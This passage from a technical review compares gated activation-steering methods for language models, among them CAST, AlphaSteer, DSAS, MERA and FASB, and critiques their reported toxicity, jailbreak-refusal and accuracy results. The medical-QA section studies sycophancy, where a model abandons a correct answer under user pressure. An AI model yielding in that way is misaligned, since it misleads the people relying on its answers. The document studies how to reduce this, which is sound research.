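A switch can also fail by misclassifying a whole class of ordinary prompts. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran CAST on three models with two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH500. All three models scored 0% on both sets, though without steering they had solved 79% to 96% of the GSM8K problems. Sheng and colleagues think the switch classified the maths problems as malicious and so triggered refusals.

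The results include only overall accuracy, not paired records of each answer with and without steering. But because accuracy with CAST was zero, CAST must have broken every answer that was previously correct. Yet on XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, Llama-3.1-8B answered 90.0% with CAST, compared with 92.4% unsteered. A low false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless prompt is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

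Sheng and colleagues tested CAST as a competitor to their own method, and a different threshold might have spared the maths problems. But the original evaluation was unlikely to expose this weakness, because its harmless test prompts came from the same dataset as its harmless training prompts. A smoother gate would soften the jump at the threshold, but it might not solve the problem, because a prompt far on the wrong side would still get nearly the full edit.

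### An edit that vanishes on ordinary inputs

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues propose instead, has no separate gate. It computes the edit from the activation itself:

h′ = h + αMh

The matrix M should turn the activation from an ordinary prompt into something close to zero and the activation from a malicious prompt into something close to the refusal vector r.

To achieve the first aim, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the null space, the set of directions in which these activations have almost no component. A projection P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this space, so Ph is close to zero for a typical harmless prompt. They then fit a second matrix W so that WPh is as close as possible to r for malicious prompts, with a penalty against overfitting. The final matrix is M = WP.

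Suppose activations have two entries, and those of harmless prompts, such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), all lie along the first axis. P then sets the first entry to zero and keeps the second. If a typical malicious prompt has the activation (3, 2), P maps it to (0, 2), which W turns into r. A new harmless prompt at (4, 0.1) gets one twentieth of r, because its second entry is one twentieth as large. The edit therefore grows gradually with the unusual part of the activation and needs no threshold.

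The guarantee covers only harmless prompts that resemble those in the training set. It is also approximate, because real activations usually have some component in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the weakest directions as empty.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. The "always on" column uses AlphaSteer's refusal vector on every prompt.

| Model | Unsteered | Always on | CAST | AlphaSteer |
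|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 65% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 79% | 0% | 0% | 79% |

On MATH500, AlphaSteer's scores were within two points of the unsteered ones. Meanwhile, the average share of jailbreak attempts that the models resisted rose from between 21% and 48% to between 92% and 98%. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals.)

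These are strong results, but the maths scores are totals and don't measure how many correct answers became wrong. On XSTest, the share of safe questions answered fell by 1.2 to 2.8 points, so AlphaSteer made each model refuse at least that share of questions it had previously answered.

The approach works only if the inputs that need the edit use directions that ordinary inputs barely use. That is plausible for jailbreaks but less so for mistakes on everyday questions, where right and wrong answers may share most of their directions, as Liu found in medical reasoning.

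Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, found a similar limit inside the attention mechanism. An attention head weights earlier tokens by matching a "query" vector from the current token against a "key" vector from each earlier one. Luo and colleagues steered the queries toward truthfulness, then removed from the steering vector the main directions in which keys vary on ordinary tasks. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of this variation preserved performance on those tasks but eliminated most of the gain in truthfulness. Some loss was inevitable, because a steered query can act only by changing how it matches the keys. Their own method therefore blocks only shifts of attention from important tokens to unimportant ones.

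### A strength for each token and layer

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, keeps a separate gate but replaces the switch with a number g between 0 and 1. It computes a new g for every token at every steered layer. If T(h) is the activation that some other steering method would produce, DSAS moves h only part of the way there:

h′ = (1 − g)h + gT(h)

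With the ordinary edit, T(h) = h + αv, this simplifies to h′ = h + gαv. The gate is a linear probe whose score passes through a sigmoid function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

w and b are learned. A score of 2 gives g = 0.88, a score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Tokens with similar scores therefore get similar edits, without the abrupt jump.

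For toxicity, the training data are three sets of 32 sentences from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset: toxic sentences, non-toxic "targets", and non-toxic "controls". The toxic and target sentences determine the edit, while the toxic and control sentences train the gate. Separate controls matter when the desired behaviour is narrow. If the targets were all refusals, for example, a gate trained on them would have no examples of ordinary text that should be left unedited.

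Nobody has labelled which words make each training sentence toxic, so DSAS averages the activations over the whole sentence. It compresses each average to five numbers and trains one probe per layer on them. During generation, it applies these probes to single tokens, although they were trained on sentence averages.

The resulting gate is useful but imprecise. On 600 new comments, half of them toxic, it classified 76% to 80% correctly, depending on the model. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tested it on posts in which people had marked the toxic passages. Its AUROC for distinguishing toxic tokens from other tokens within a toxic post was 0.70 to 0.76.

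The sigmoid never reaches zero, so DSAS, unlike CAST, edits every token at least slightly. Users also tend to pair DSAS with a larger α, often about twice the usual value, which enlarges the edit that remains when g is near zero. If the probe has learned nothing useful, g stays near 0.5 everywhere. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues regard this as a safe fallback because it applies the original edit at half strength, but it still steers every token of an answer that was already correct. Users can reduce this risk by switching off layers whose probes are inaccurate, though the researchers did not do this in their main toxicity tests.

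The next table compares the methods on toxicity and on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% of its original value or raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Each cell gives toxicity, then MMLU accuracy.

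| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% / 60.8% | 18.5% / 53.1% | 29.4% / 74.2% |
| CAST | 11.5% / 59.1% | 14.1% / 53.1% | 11.1% / 74.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% / 60.0% | 6.9% / 52.9% | 16.3% / 72.7% |
| Difference in means, always on | 13.7% / 60.0% | 4.5% / 51.8% | 14.2% / 73.1% |
| The same edit with DSAS | 8.6% / 59.8% | 3.5% / 51.8% | 9.8% / 73.0% |

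DSAS has the lowest toxicity in every column, and it also beat MERA, an adaptive method by Hedström and colleagues. But its MMLU scores are no higher than those of the same edit without a gate. Because the researchers chose steering strengths to minimise toxicity within a fixed budget, the benefit of the gate is lower toxicity, not better-preserved answers. On the larger Qwen model, CAST had MMLU accuracy 1.3 points higher than DSAS, but slightly more toxicity.

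A comparison at preset strengths better shows how much damage the gate prevents. On the smaller Qwen model, the always-on edit at strength 1 cut toxicity to 12.1% and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.3 points. With DSAS at strength 2, toxicity fell to 11.2% and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On Gemma 2, the same comparison showed lower toxicity with DSAS but no difference in MMLU accuracy.

All these are general capability scores. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues do not count how many correct MMLU answers became wrong.

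AlphaSteer's weaker results here are compatible with those of Sheng and colleagues. Its matrix has far more parameters than a DSAS probe, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that it overfits when examples are scarce. For example, if AlphaSteer learns from 32 ordinary sentences, their averaged activations span at most 32 of more than a thousand directions. The remaining directions appear unused, even though other ordinary text uses many of them.

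### Choosing dimensions as well as tokens

Even a well-timed edit may change more of the activation than it needs to. When CAST or DSAS steers, it adds the whole vector, including entries for dimensions that carry little information about the behaviour or already look as they should. *GAPS* describes two gates that work on top of CAST or DSAS to select individual dimensions, while CAST or DSAS still controls the timing.

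The fixed gate keeps only dimensions that reliably separate the unwanted concept from the desired one. It computes an AUROC for each dimension, using the dimension's value as the score, and discards any dimension whose AUROC lies within seven standard errors of 0.5. With 700 examples of each concept, that range is about 0.39 to 0.61. A very low AUROC is as useful as a very high one because it means the unwanted concept lowers the dimension's value.

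The running gate asks of each remaining dimension, at every token, whether its current value x looks more like the unwanted concept or the desired one. It models the values for each concept as a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a mean and spread estimated from the examples. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that x came from the unwanted concept, assuming that both are equally likely beforehand:

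P(unwanted | x) = p(x | unwanted) / (p(x | unwanted) + p(x | desired))

The gate steers the dimension only if this posterior probability exceeds one half.

For example, a dimension might have a mean of 2 for toxic text and 0 for non-toxic text, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the value is 1.5, the heights of the two curves are proportional to e^−0.125 = 0.88 and e^−1.125 = 0.32. The posterior probability that the text is toxic is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.32), or about 0.73, so the gate applies steering. The steering vector's entry for this dimension is 0 − 2 = −2. With α = 0.5 and the token gate fully open, steering lowers the value from 1.5 to 0.5.

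If the value is 0.4 instead, the heights are 0.28 and 0.92, the posterior is 0.23, and the gate leaves the dimension unchanged. A dense edit would have moved the value to −0.6, beyond the non-toxic mean.

Assuming equal odds biases the gate towards intervening when the unwanted concept is rare. If only 5% of the tokens reaching this gate were toxic, the odds for x = 1.5 would be 2.72 × 0.05/0.95, or 0.14. The posterior would be about 0.13, and the gate would not fire. The token-level gate may raise the proportion of toxic tokens well above 5%, but the size of the increase depends on its false alarm rate. *GAPS* lists the equal-odds assumption as a limitation and suggests a lower prior where most text is harmless.

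*GAPS* used the same two limits on capability loss as the DSAS table. Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters produced toxic text in 6.52% of continuations without steering and 3.52% with DSAS. Adding the fixed dimension gate to DSAS lowered the rate to 2.06%, adding the running gate instead lowered it to 1.26%, and adding both lowered it to 0.48%. On Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters, DSAS reduced the rate from 6.42% to 4.06%. Adding both gates lowered it to 2.32%, but adding only the running gate lowered it further, to 1.86%.

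The running gate, which compares both curves, did better in all eight combinations of model, token gate and task than a simpler rule that steers whenever a value lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the unwanted mean. The simpler rule would have steered the value of 0.4 in the example above.

The evidence about correct answers is even more indirect than for DSAS. *GAPS* reports the average probability that the model gives to the correct option on MMLU, rather than its accuracy. On Gemma-3 this was 0.586 without steering, 0.573 with DSAS and 0.569 with the dimension gates added. This average can fall without any answer changing. The results show that selecting dimensions allows stronger suppression within a set limit on capability loss, but they don't show that it breaks fewer correct answers.

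### Two gates for medical questions

In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring breakage. Their models answer questions about a patient record while a user insists on something false. "Hallucination" here means stating something that the record does not support, and "sycophancy" means giving up a correct answer under pressure from the user. Each behaviour has its own gate, attention heads and steering directions. For each behaviour b, the edit to a chosen head's output h is

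h′ = h + α_b s_b ρ(t) σ v

The vector v is the difference in means between good and bad replies, scaled to length 1, and σ is how much the head's output normally varies. The other three factors set the strength:

- The base strength α_b is fixed in advance for each model. Tripathi and colleagues tried several values on 20 validation pairs and kept the smallest that changed the behaviour while automatic checks still found the answers accurate and fluent.
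- The gate s_b is a number between 0 and 1 from a detector that examines the user's latest message. One detector responds to false claims and the other to pressure.
- The decay ρ(t) shrinks the edit after the first few tokens of the reply.

Suppose that α_b = 6, σ = 0.1 and the gate value is 0.8. The push is 0.48 at the start, when ρ is 1, and 0.12 once ρ has fallen to 0.25. For an ordinary question with a gate value of 0.02, the push starts at 0.012. The decay in ρ weakens the push on later tokens, but the first few tokens of a reply often determine the answer, so a mistaken edit there could still do most of its damage.

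The main test used 200 reconstructed hospital discharge summaries. For each one, the model first answered a neutral question. The user then made four increasingly forceful attempts to change the answer, from a bare contradiction to a claim that a named doctor had verified the false fact. Each summary was used in three versions of the test, one for sycophancy, one for hallucination and one for both together, for a total of 600 conversations per model. Another language model judged which attempt, if any, made the model give in.

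The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma held out longer with steering in 551 conversations and gave in sooner in 12. For Gemma-3-12B, the counts were 487 and 48. Tripathi and colleagues call these outcomes "rescue" and "harm". The counts come from paired runs, but they aren't fix and break rates, because a model that gives in at the fourth attempt instead of the first counts as rescued even though it still ends up wrong.

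The harm rate also depends on the denominator. Unsteered MedGemma gave in during 570 of the 600 conversations, so it kept its correct answer in only 30 (5%), which left few correct outcomes for steering to break. The 12 harms are 2% of all conversations, but the break rate among those 30 would be 40% if all 12 came from them and zero if none did.

Ordinary questions, where the model is usually right, are therefore the more important test of over-correction. Each model answered 625 ordinary questions that called for no change in its answer. The hallucination gate opened by mistake on about 4% of them and the sycophancy gate on about 2%. Steered and unsteered answers were almost identical, with an average BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning, of about 0.997 out of 1.

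But two similar answers can differ in whether they are correct. One of the study's examples depends on whether a patient's potassium is 4.2 or 6.2 mmol/L, and changing that digit would barely affect the similarity of two long answers. The average also consists mostly of replies that the gates hardly changed. Tripathi and colleagues do not report how many correct answers to ordinary questions became wrong. They also didn't test an always-on version, so the results can't show how much damage the gates prevented.

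A smaller test examined cases where the user is right to object. In 100 conversations, the researchers inserted a wrong answer and then asked the model to recheck the record and correct itself. The gates should have stayed low, but MedGemma's hallucination gate averaged 0.993, close to its maximum, and its sycophancy gate averaged 0.503. The two gates averaged about 0.5 in Gemma-3-12B. MedGemma still rejected information that the record supported in only two cases, and Gemma-3-12B in none. The gates had largely failed to distinguish legitimate corrections from false claims, so the low number of failures came from the models' tolerance of the edit.

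## Gates that predict an error and set the size of the edit

On ordinary questions, a context gate often can't identify mistakes by the kind of text, because a model may get one exam question right and a very similar one wrong. Several methods therefore train a probe to estimate from the activations how likely the model is to be wrong, and use that estimate to set whether to steer and how strongly.

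### The smallest edit that lowers the predicted error

In Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), Hedström and colleagues train a separate linear probe for each layer to predict the size of an error. They define the error as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. If a text message is spam and the model gives "spam" a probability of 0.7, the error is 0.3. Each probe predicts this number from the activation h as the weighted sum wᵀh, also written w·h.

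MERA then looks for the smallest edit v that brings the predicted error down to α. In MERA, α is a limit on the predicted error, not a steering strength. With ‖v‖ for the length of v, the problem is

minimise ‖v‖² subject to wᵀ(h + v) ≤ α

If the predicted error is already at or below α, the smallest edit is no edit. If it is above α, only movement along w helps, because any part of v at right angles to w makes the edit longer without changing the prediction. The best edit is therefore some multiple λw. It should just reach the limit, so wᵀh + λ‖w‖² = α. Solving for λ gives the rule:

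- v = 0 if wᵀh ≤ α
- v = ((α − wᵀh)/‖w‖²)w if wᵀh > α

The multiplier in the second line is negative, because w points toward higher error and the edit has to go the other way. (The paper also prints a compact formula, λ = max(0, (α − wᵀh)/‖w‖²), which has a sign slip. Taken literally, it would steer only the activations with a low predicted error, and would raise that error to α.)

Suppose that w = (0.3, 0.4), so ‖w‖² = 0.25, and that the limit on predicted error is α = 0.4. An activation of (1, 1.5) has a predicted error of 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the multiplier is (0.4 − 0.9)/0.25 = −2 and the edit is (−0.6, −0.8). This edit has length 1 and moves the activation to (0.4, 0.7), where the predicted error is 0.4. Changing only the second entry would take an edit of length 1.25 to reach the same limit. An activation of (1, 0.5) has a predicted error of 0.5, so its edit is (−0.12, −0.16), one fifth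 as long as the first. An activation of (1, 0.25) has a predicted error of 0.4 and is not edited.

The edit thus grows from zero as the prediction passes the limit, without the jump that CAST makes at its threshold. A correct answer that barely triggers the gate receives a tiny push, but nothing in the rule prevents a large push to a correct answer that the probe rates as very likely wrong. The rule also guarantees a fall only in the predicted error. The true error falls only if moving along w improves the model's answers.

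MERA applies the rule at every layer and every token position, using each layer's own probe. Hedström and colleagues trained the probes only on the token that gives the answer, and found in four spot checks that they predicted about as well at other positions. Steering everywhere gave better accuracy than steering only the best layer or only the generated tokens. But it also gives the gate many chances to trigger an unnecessary edit. With 16 layers and a 100-token prompt, there are 1,600 checks, and MERA leaves a correct answer unedited only if the predicted error stays at or below α in all of them.

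### Choosing the limit, or declining to steer

A limit of 0.9 would almost never trigger an edit, and a limit of 0.1 would trigger one almost everywhere. To choose, Hedström and colleagues set aside a calibration set of labelled examples that the probes have not seen. They measure accuracy on it without steering and then with steering at each of K candidate limits. A candidate qualifies only if it raises accuracy by more than

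b = √(log(2K/δ)/(2N))

where N is the number of calibration examples and δ is the accepted risk of being fooled by chance. MERA uses the qualifying candidate with the largest gain. If none qualifies, it does not steer that task at all, which Hedström and colleagues call global abstention.

With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the margin b is about 6.2 percentage points. Hedström and colleagues had only 250 calibration examples for most tasks, which raises b to 12.3 points, or a net gain of at least 31 answers. Calibration took ten minutes to an hour for each model and task.

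The margin is too small to guarantee the stated 99% confidence. The proof in the appendix assumes that each example contributes a value between 0 and 1, which is true for accuracy. For a change in accuracy, the values range from −1 for a broken answer to +1 for a repaired one. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, in which the margin is proportional to this range, so the margin must be twice as large, at 12.3 points with 1,000 examples and 24.7 with 250. These margins cover the worst case, and a net gain of 31 answers in 250 (12.4 points) would rarely be due to luck, even though it falls below the larger margin.

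Even with the right margin, the guarantee would cover only average accuracy on data like the calibration set. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 calibration questions correctly, and steering repairs 150 of the wrong answers and breaks 20 of the right ones. Accuracy rises by 13 points, which exceeds even the doubled margin, but steering has broken 2.5% of the correct answers. The guarantee also no longer applies if later questions are unlike the calibration set. Hedström and colleagues warn that steering for one task may harm performance on others.

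A strict margin protects accurate models, if only because they have little room to improve. With 250 examples, the required gain is 12.3 points, which is impossible for a model that is already right more than 87.7% of the time, so MERA should never steer it. In the published results, however, MERA steered a version of Gemma-2-2B that scored 90.0% on a sentiment test without steering, for a small gain. Either the calibration examples were harder than the test examples or the margin used was smaller than the formula gives.

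### What MERA gained, and how often it abstained

Hedström and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on five classification tasks. They read each answer both from the probabilities at the last prompt token and from the first valid label in the generated text, which gives twelve results per task.

They score each result by Steering Performance Impact (SPI). SPI is the change in accuracy divided by the share of answers that were wrong before steering if accuracy rises, or the share that were right if it falls. It runs from −1, where accuracy drops to zero, to +1, where every answer is correct. The counts below come from their main results table.

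| Task | Gains | No change | Losses | Largest SPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions on financial news | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Spam detection | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Financial sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| MMLU, high-school subjects | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |
| MMLU, professional subjects | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

Accuracy did not change in 34 of the 60 results. This is the best available estimate of how often MERA abstained, although in a few of these cases it could have steered and left accuracy the same. Each of the two losses was one question out of 210.

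Calibration prevented some edits from breaking every correct answer. When Hedström and colleagues added the weights of a yes-or-no probe as a fixed vector, without calibration, accuracy fell to zero in six of the 60 results. When they applied MERA's rule and calibration to the same probe, five of those six results showed no change and the sixth improved.

The gains are harder to interpret because SPI is a net figure. When SPI is positive, it equals F − B × a/(1 − a), where F is the fix rate, B is the break rate and a is the baseline accuracy. At a baseline of 40%, an SPI of 0.5 could mean that steering repaired half of the errors and broke no correct answers, or that it repaired 90% of the errors and broke 60% of the correct answers.

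The accuracy figures suggest that something like the second case happened on the two tasks with only two labels. In the spam test, five of the twelve unsteered results were exactly 10.8% and one was exactly 89.2%, which are the scores models would get by giving every message the same label. After steering, three of the most improved results were about 89%. A model that switched from always giving the rarer label to always giving the more common one would go from 10.8% to 89.2%, repairing 223 answers and breaking all 27 correct ones. Its SPI would be 0.88.

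The yes/no task shows the same pattern. When answers were read from the last prompt token, the six models' accuracy was between 33% and 64% before steering and between 66% and 70% after it, close to the 67.5% that always answering "No" would score. On the high-school MMLU questions, where no letter is correct more than 31% of the time, a shift toward one label could gain little, and MERA gained in only one of twelve results.

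None of this proves that MERA only changed which label the models chose most often. Hedström and colleagues tracked individual answers in runs without the safety margin, and they report that MERA generally corrected more wrong answers and broke fewer right ones than the methods they compared it with, though it still broke some.

In toxicity tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, MERA improved on plain ITI in every model, though DSAS mostly did better than MERA.

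### Rewinding an answer that has started to go wrong

MERA's tests use tasks where a single token determines the answer. In a longer answer, the model may write several words before a probe can detect an error, which by then is already part of the text the model continues from. Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), by Cheng and colleagues, addresses this by deleting the last few tokens and regenerating them.

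Like ITI, FASB trains a probe for each attention head and keeps the most accurate, in this case 24. The probes' weights also serve as the steering vectors. While the model writes, FASB works as follows:

1. From the tenth token onward, it averages the 24 probes' estimates of the chance that the answer so far is untruthful. Call this average p.
2. If p stays at or below a threshold β, usually 0.4 or 0.5, the model simply continues.
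3. If p exceeds β, FASB deletes the last ten tokens.
4. The model rewrites those tokens and the rest of the answer with steering of strength pα, where α is again a fixed strength.

With α = 60, an estimate of 0.5 gives a strength of 30 and an estimate of 0.7 gives 42. After rewinding, FASB stops checking and steers every remaining token at the same strength, so one false alarm early in a correct answer causes it to steer nearly the whole answer.

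The table compares FASB with the TruthfulQA results already given for LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The last row shows a variant that uses differences in means instead of trained probes.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.8% | 99.5% | 66.5% |
| ITI | 94.5% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| FASB with probes | 93.9% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| FASB with differences in means | 88.4% | 95.0% | 83.9% |

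Without rewinding, FASB steered only from the point of detection onward, and its combined score was 62.1%, lower than with no steering at all. Reading the partial answer also helped, as a version that judged from the question alone scored 72.6%. The probes rated most TruthfulQA questions between 0.3 and 0.5 for truthfulness, too narrow a range to separate the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Scaling the strength by p did not improve the combined score, since a fixed strength after each rewind scored 82.1%. Scaling did help on multiple-choice questions, where FASB picked the best answer 48.7% of the time with it and 43.0% without.

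Cheng and colleagues' own counts imply that FASB intervenes in correct generations, although they write that it does not. FASB rewound 407 answers at β = 0.4 and 400 at β = 0.5, but they do not report the total number of answers. If the counts cover all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, about 271 of the unsteered answers were untruthful, so at least 136 of the 407 rewound answers were truthful, a false-alarm rate of at least 25%. If the counts cover only half of the benchmark, which is plausible because the evaluation used two rounds of cross-validation, FASB rewound almost every answer.

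With β = 0, the gate fires on every answer at the first check, and the combined score was 78.2%, only 2.4 points lower than at β = 0.4. This result also shows that most of the improvement over the unsteered model does not depend on choosing which answers to steer.

The loss of informative answers is also hard to attribute. Only 84.4% of answers were informative both at α = 2, a strength too low to make the model noticeably more truthful, and at β = 0.9, where the gate should seldom fire. Something in how FASB's text was generated or scored, apart from the steering, may account for about 15 points of the loss.

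On six other multiple-choice tasks, average accuracy rose from 65.1% to 78.8%. Most of the gain came from three tasks on everyday reasoning and inference. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on MMLU and by 0.6 points on a sentiment task with a baseline of 92.2%. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many correct answers became wrong in any of these tests.

The extra computation is modest because the probes use activations that the model computes anyway, and each rewind adds ten tokens. Rewriting the whole answer after it is complete scored slightly higher (82.0%) but roughly doubles the computation for each answer that FASB rewrites. An application that streams text would have to hold back the latest ten tokens, or users would see them disappear during a rewind.

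### A good warning does not make a good repair

MERA and FASB both assume that steering can repair the errors their probes find. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests a related assumption by prompting a model to revise its answers rather than steering it. Revising the answers that a probe flagged as likely errors in step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy. Replacing the probe with an oracle that flagged exactly the wrong answers removed the gate's mistakes, but accuracy still rose by only 1%.

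With a perfect gate, the change in accuracy is (1 − a)F, so the fix rate must have been very low. The researchers suggest that the model writes its correction with the same flawed computation that produced the error. Replacing the activations of a wrong solution with those of a correct one sharply lowered accuracy. Liu's probe-gated edit for medical questions also brought no significant improvement.

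*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) shows that the effect of a probe-triggered repair depends greatly on its type. In five models, a probe achieved an AUROC above 0.98 at detecting errors that the researchers had inserted into the reasoning, but it did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. One repair triggered by the probe, called replace-prior, broke correct solutions at nearly the rate at which it rescued wrong ones. If the first rate is a share of correct solutions and the second a share of wrong ones, this repair does net harm in any model that is right much more than half the time. Another repair, called branch-and-pick, produced a net gain in all five models. It broke no correct solutions in Llama-3.1-8B, though it broke a few in others.

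### Changing the stated confidence instead of the answer

If a probe can recognise a likely error that no edit can fix, the model can at least stop presenting the answer as certain. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced probe-conditioned head intervention (PCHI) for this purpose. For each maths problem, the model fills in three fields in order: its reasoning, its answer, and "yes" or "no" for whether it is confident. PCHI acts only after the model has written the answer, so it cannot make a correct answer wrong, but it can still over-correct by making the model say it is not confident in a correct answer.

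Qwen3-4B said "yes" on 97.5% of problems, so its stated confidence was nearly useless as a warning. The researchers trained a probe to tell wrong answers marked "yes" from correct answers marked "yes". It reads the activation at layer 18 on the fixed tokens between the answer and the confidence value. If its estimate p is below 0.5, PCHI does nothing. Otherwise, it rescales the output z of each attention head in the next four layers:

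z′ = (1 + (g − 1)p)z

Each head has its own learned number g. With g = 0.2 and p = 0.9, the head keeps 28% of its output, and with g = 1 its output is unchanged. Training pushes wrong answers toward "no" and penalises any correct answer that loses more than 30% of its original lead for "yes". Another penalty keeps most values of g near 1. Because the edits come after layer 18, they do not change the probe's input at that token. MERA, by contrast, edits early layers and then uses probes in later layers to evaluate the result.

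Applying PCHI at the last token before the confidence value changed 82.2% of Qwen's wrong "yes" answers to "no", along with 10.8% of its correct ones. Applying it at the five preceding tokens instead changed 63.3% of the wrong answers and 5.1% of the correct ones. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 21.9% to 9.2% with the five-token edit and to 11.7% with the last-token edit. On Gemma3-4B, where the probe was weaker, the last-token edit changed 52.5% of wrong "yes" answers and 11.6% of correct ones, while the five-token edit changed only 9.5% and 0.7%.

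Baseline accuracy matters for edits to confidence as it does for edits to answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers marked "yes" are correct. At Qwen's rates, the five-token edit would withdraw confidence from 127 wrong answers and 41 correct ones. If 950 were correct, it would withdraw confidence from 32 wrong answers and 48 correct ones.

A fixed difference-in-means steering vector changed almost no confidence values in either direction, so PCHI's learned edit is much more effective. This comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributes, because Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test the learned rescaling without the probe, and the rescaling is already trained to avoid damaging correct answers.

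### Limiting the edit without predicting errors

*In-Distribution Steering* (IDS; Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the strength of an edit without estimating whether the model is wrong. A strong edit can push activations to values that never occur naturally, which makes the text incoherent. To avoid this, IDS steers as strongly as it can while keeping each activation within the range typical of the desired behaviour.

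To find that range, they collect prompts on which the model already behaves as desired and record the activation at the last token of each. They compress the activations to the few directions that account for 40% of the variation. Distance from the centre of this cloud is measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which counts in units of the cloud's own spread, so that a given step matters more in a direction where activations vary little. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the examples lie. For each token at each steered layer, IDS then chooses

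the largest α for which distance(h + αv) ≤ ε

where v is the difference in means. The answer comes from a quadratic equation. If the line along v misses the cloud entirely, IDS takes the α that brings the activation closest to it. It also skips any layer where v separates the two sets of prompts poorly.

In one dimension, suppose the cloud is centred at 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 2 standard deviations, and v = 1. The far edge of the allowed range is then 7. An activation at 1 gets α = 6 and one at 4 gets α = 3, but an activation at 5, exactly typical of the desired behaviour, still gets α = 2. IDS is therefore not a gate that protects correct answers, because it pushes every activation toward the far edge, even those that needed no change.

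Across six models and seven datasets, IDS had the best average rank by SPI, ahead of fixed-strength steering and a version of MERA. On MMLU, though, its SPI was −0.28 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 and −0.49 for the 7-billion-parameter version, so it must have broken at least 28% and 49% of their correct answers, respectively. A fixed edit of strength 1 scored −0.02 and +0.07 on the same models. Keeping activations within a normal range doesn't protect correct answers, because the activations behind wrong answers are also in that range.

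IDS kept the generated text fluent, as intended. In open-ended tests, its average perplexity was between 3.6 and 6.0, slightly above that of fixed-strength steering, while the tested version of MERA reached 11.9 on one model and sometimes produced gibberish. The comparison puts MERA at a disadvantage, because Vogels and colleagues gave it a difference-in-means vector and used one limit, calibrated on the spam data, for every task. This removed both MERA's calibration for each task and its option to abstain.

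A later method, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), reduces the strength of the edit in two situations where IDS would still steer the activation. One factor shrinks the edit when the activation already matches the desired behaviour. The other weakens it when the prompt looks unusual compared with a reference set of familiar prompts. With a cutoff at the 90th percentile, for example, a prompt at the 95th would get half the strength, and one more unusual than every reference prompt would get none.

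## Detecting unusual activations and correcting only there

COBRAS, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, weakens its edit when a prompt looks unusual. Nielsen and colleagues instead treat an unusual activation as a sign that the model is stating something false, and intervene only there. Their method combines a detector called PCNET with a correction called PC-LDCD (Probabilistic Circuit Latent Density Contrastive Decoding).

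The design follows from what the paper calls the Detection-Correction Asymmetry: activations are useful for detecting false answers, but editing them to fix those answers damages whatever else they encode. In the paper's tests, correcting every token degraded 26% to 90% of correct answers, depending on the model. PCNET therefore only reads activations, and PC-LDCD makes the correction by changing which token the model picks.

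### A score for unusual activations

A probabilistic circuit computes a density, a number that is high where examples cluster and low where they are rare. It has three kinds of unit. A leaf gives the density of a single variable, for example from a bell curve. A product unit multiplies the densities of different variables, and a sum unit takes a weighted average of the densities of different groups of examples.

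Suppose each activation has two entries, and the activations of correct answers form two equally large groups centred at (0, 0) and (4, 4), with a standard deviation of 1 in each entry. The circuit then has one product unit for each group and a sum unit that gives each a weight of one half. The density is 0.080 at (0, 0) but only 0.00005 at (4, 0), where each entry is common on its own but the combination is rare.

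In *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, Peharz (2026) explains that a product unit may combine only parts that use different variables, and a sum unit only parts that use the same ones. Under these rules, if each leaf's total probability is 1 and the weights of each sum unit add up to 1, the whole circuit's total probability is also 1, and the circuit can compute many probabilities exactly without sampling. However, some distributions need an impractically large circuit.

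The circuit's calculations are also exact only for the distribution it has learned, which may fit the data poorly. ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* describes a test in which ordinary circuits did poorly at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones until researchers added a separate estimate of uncertainty.

PCNET takes the final layer's activation at the latest token, which has 4,096 entries in the larger models. A small neural network compresses it to a vector z of 128 numbers, and the circuit computes C(z). The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood:

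S = −log C(z)

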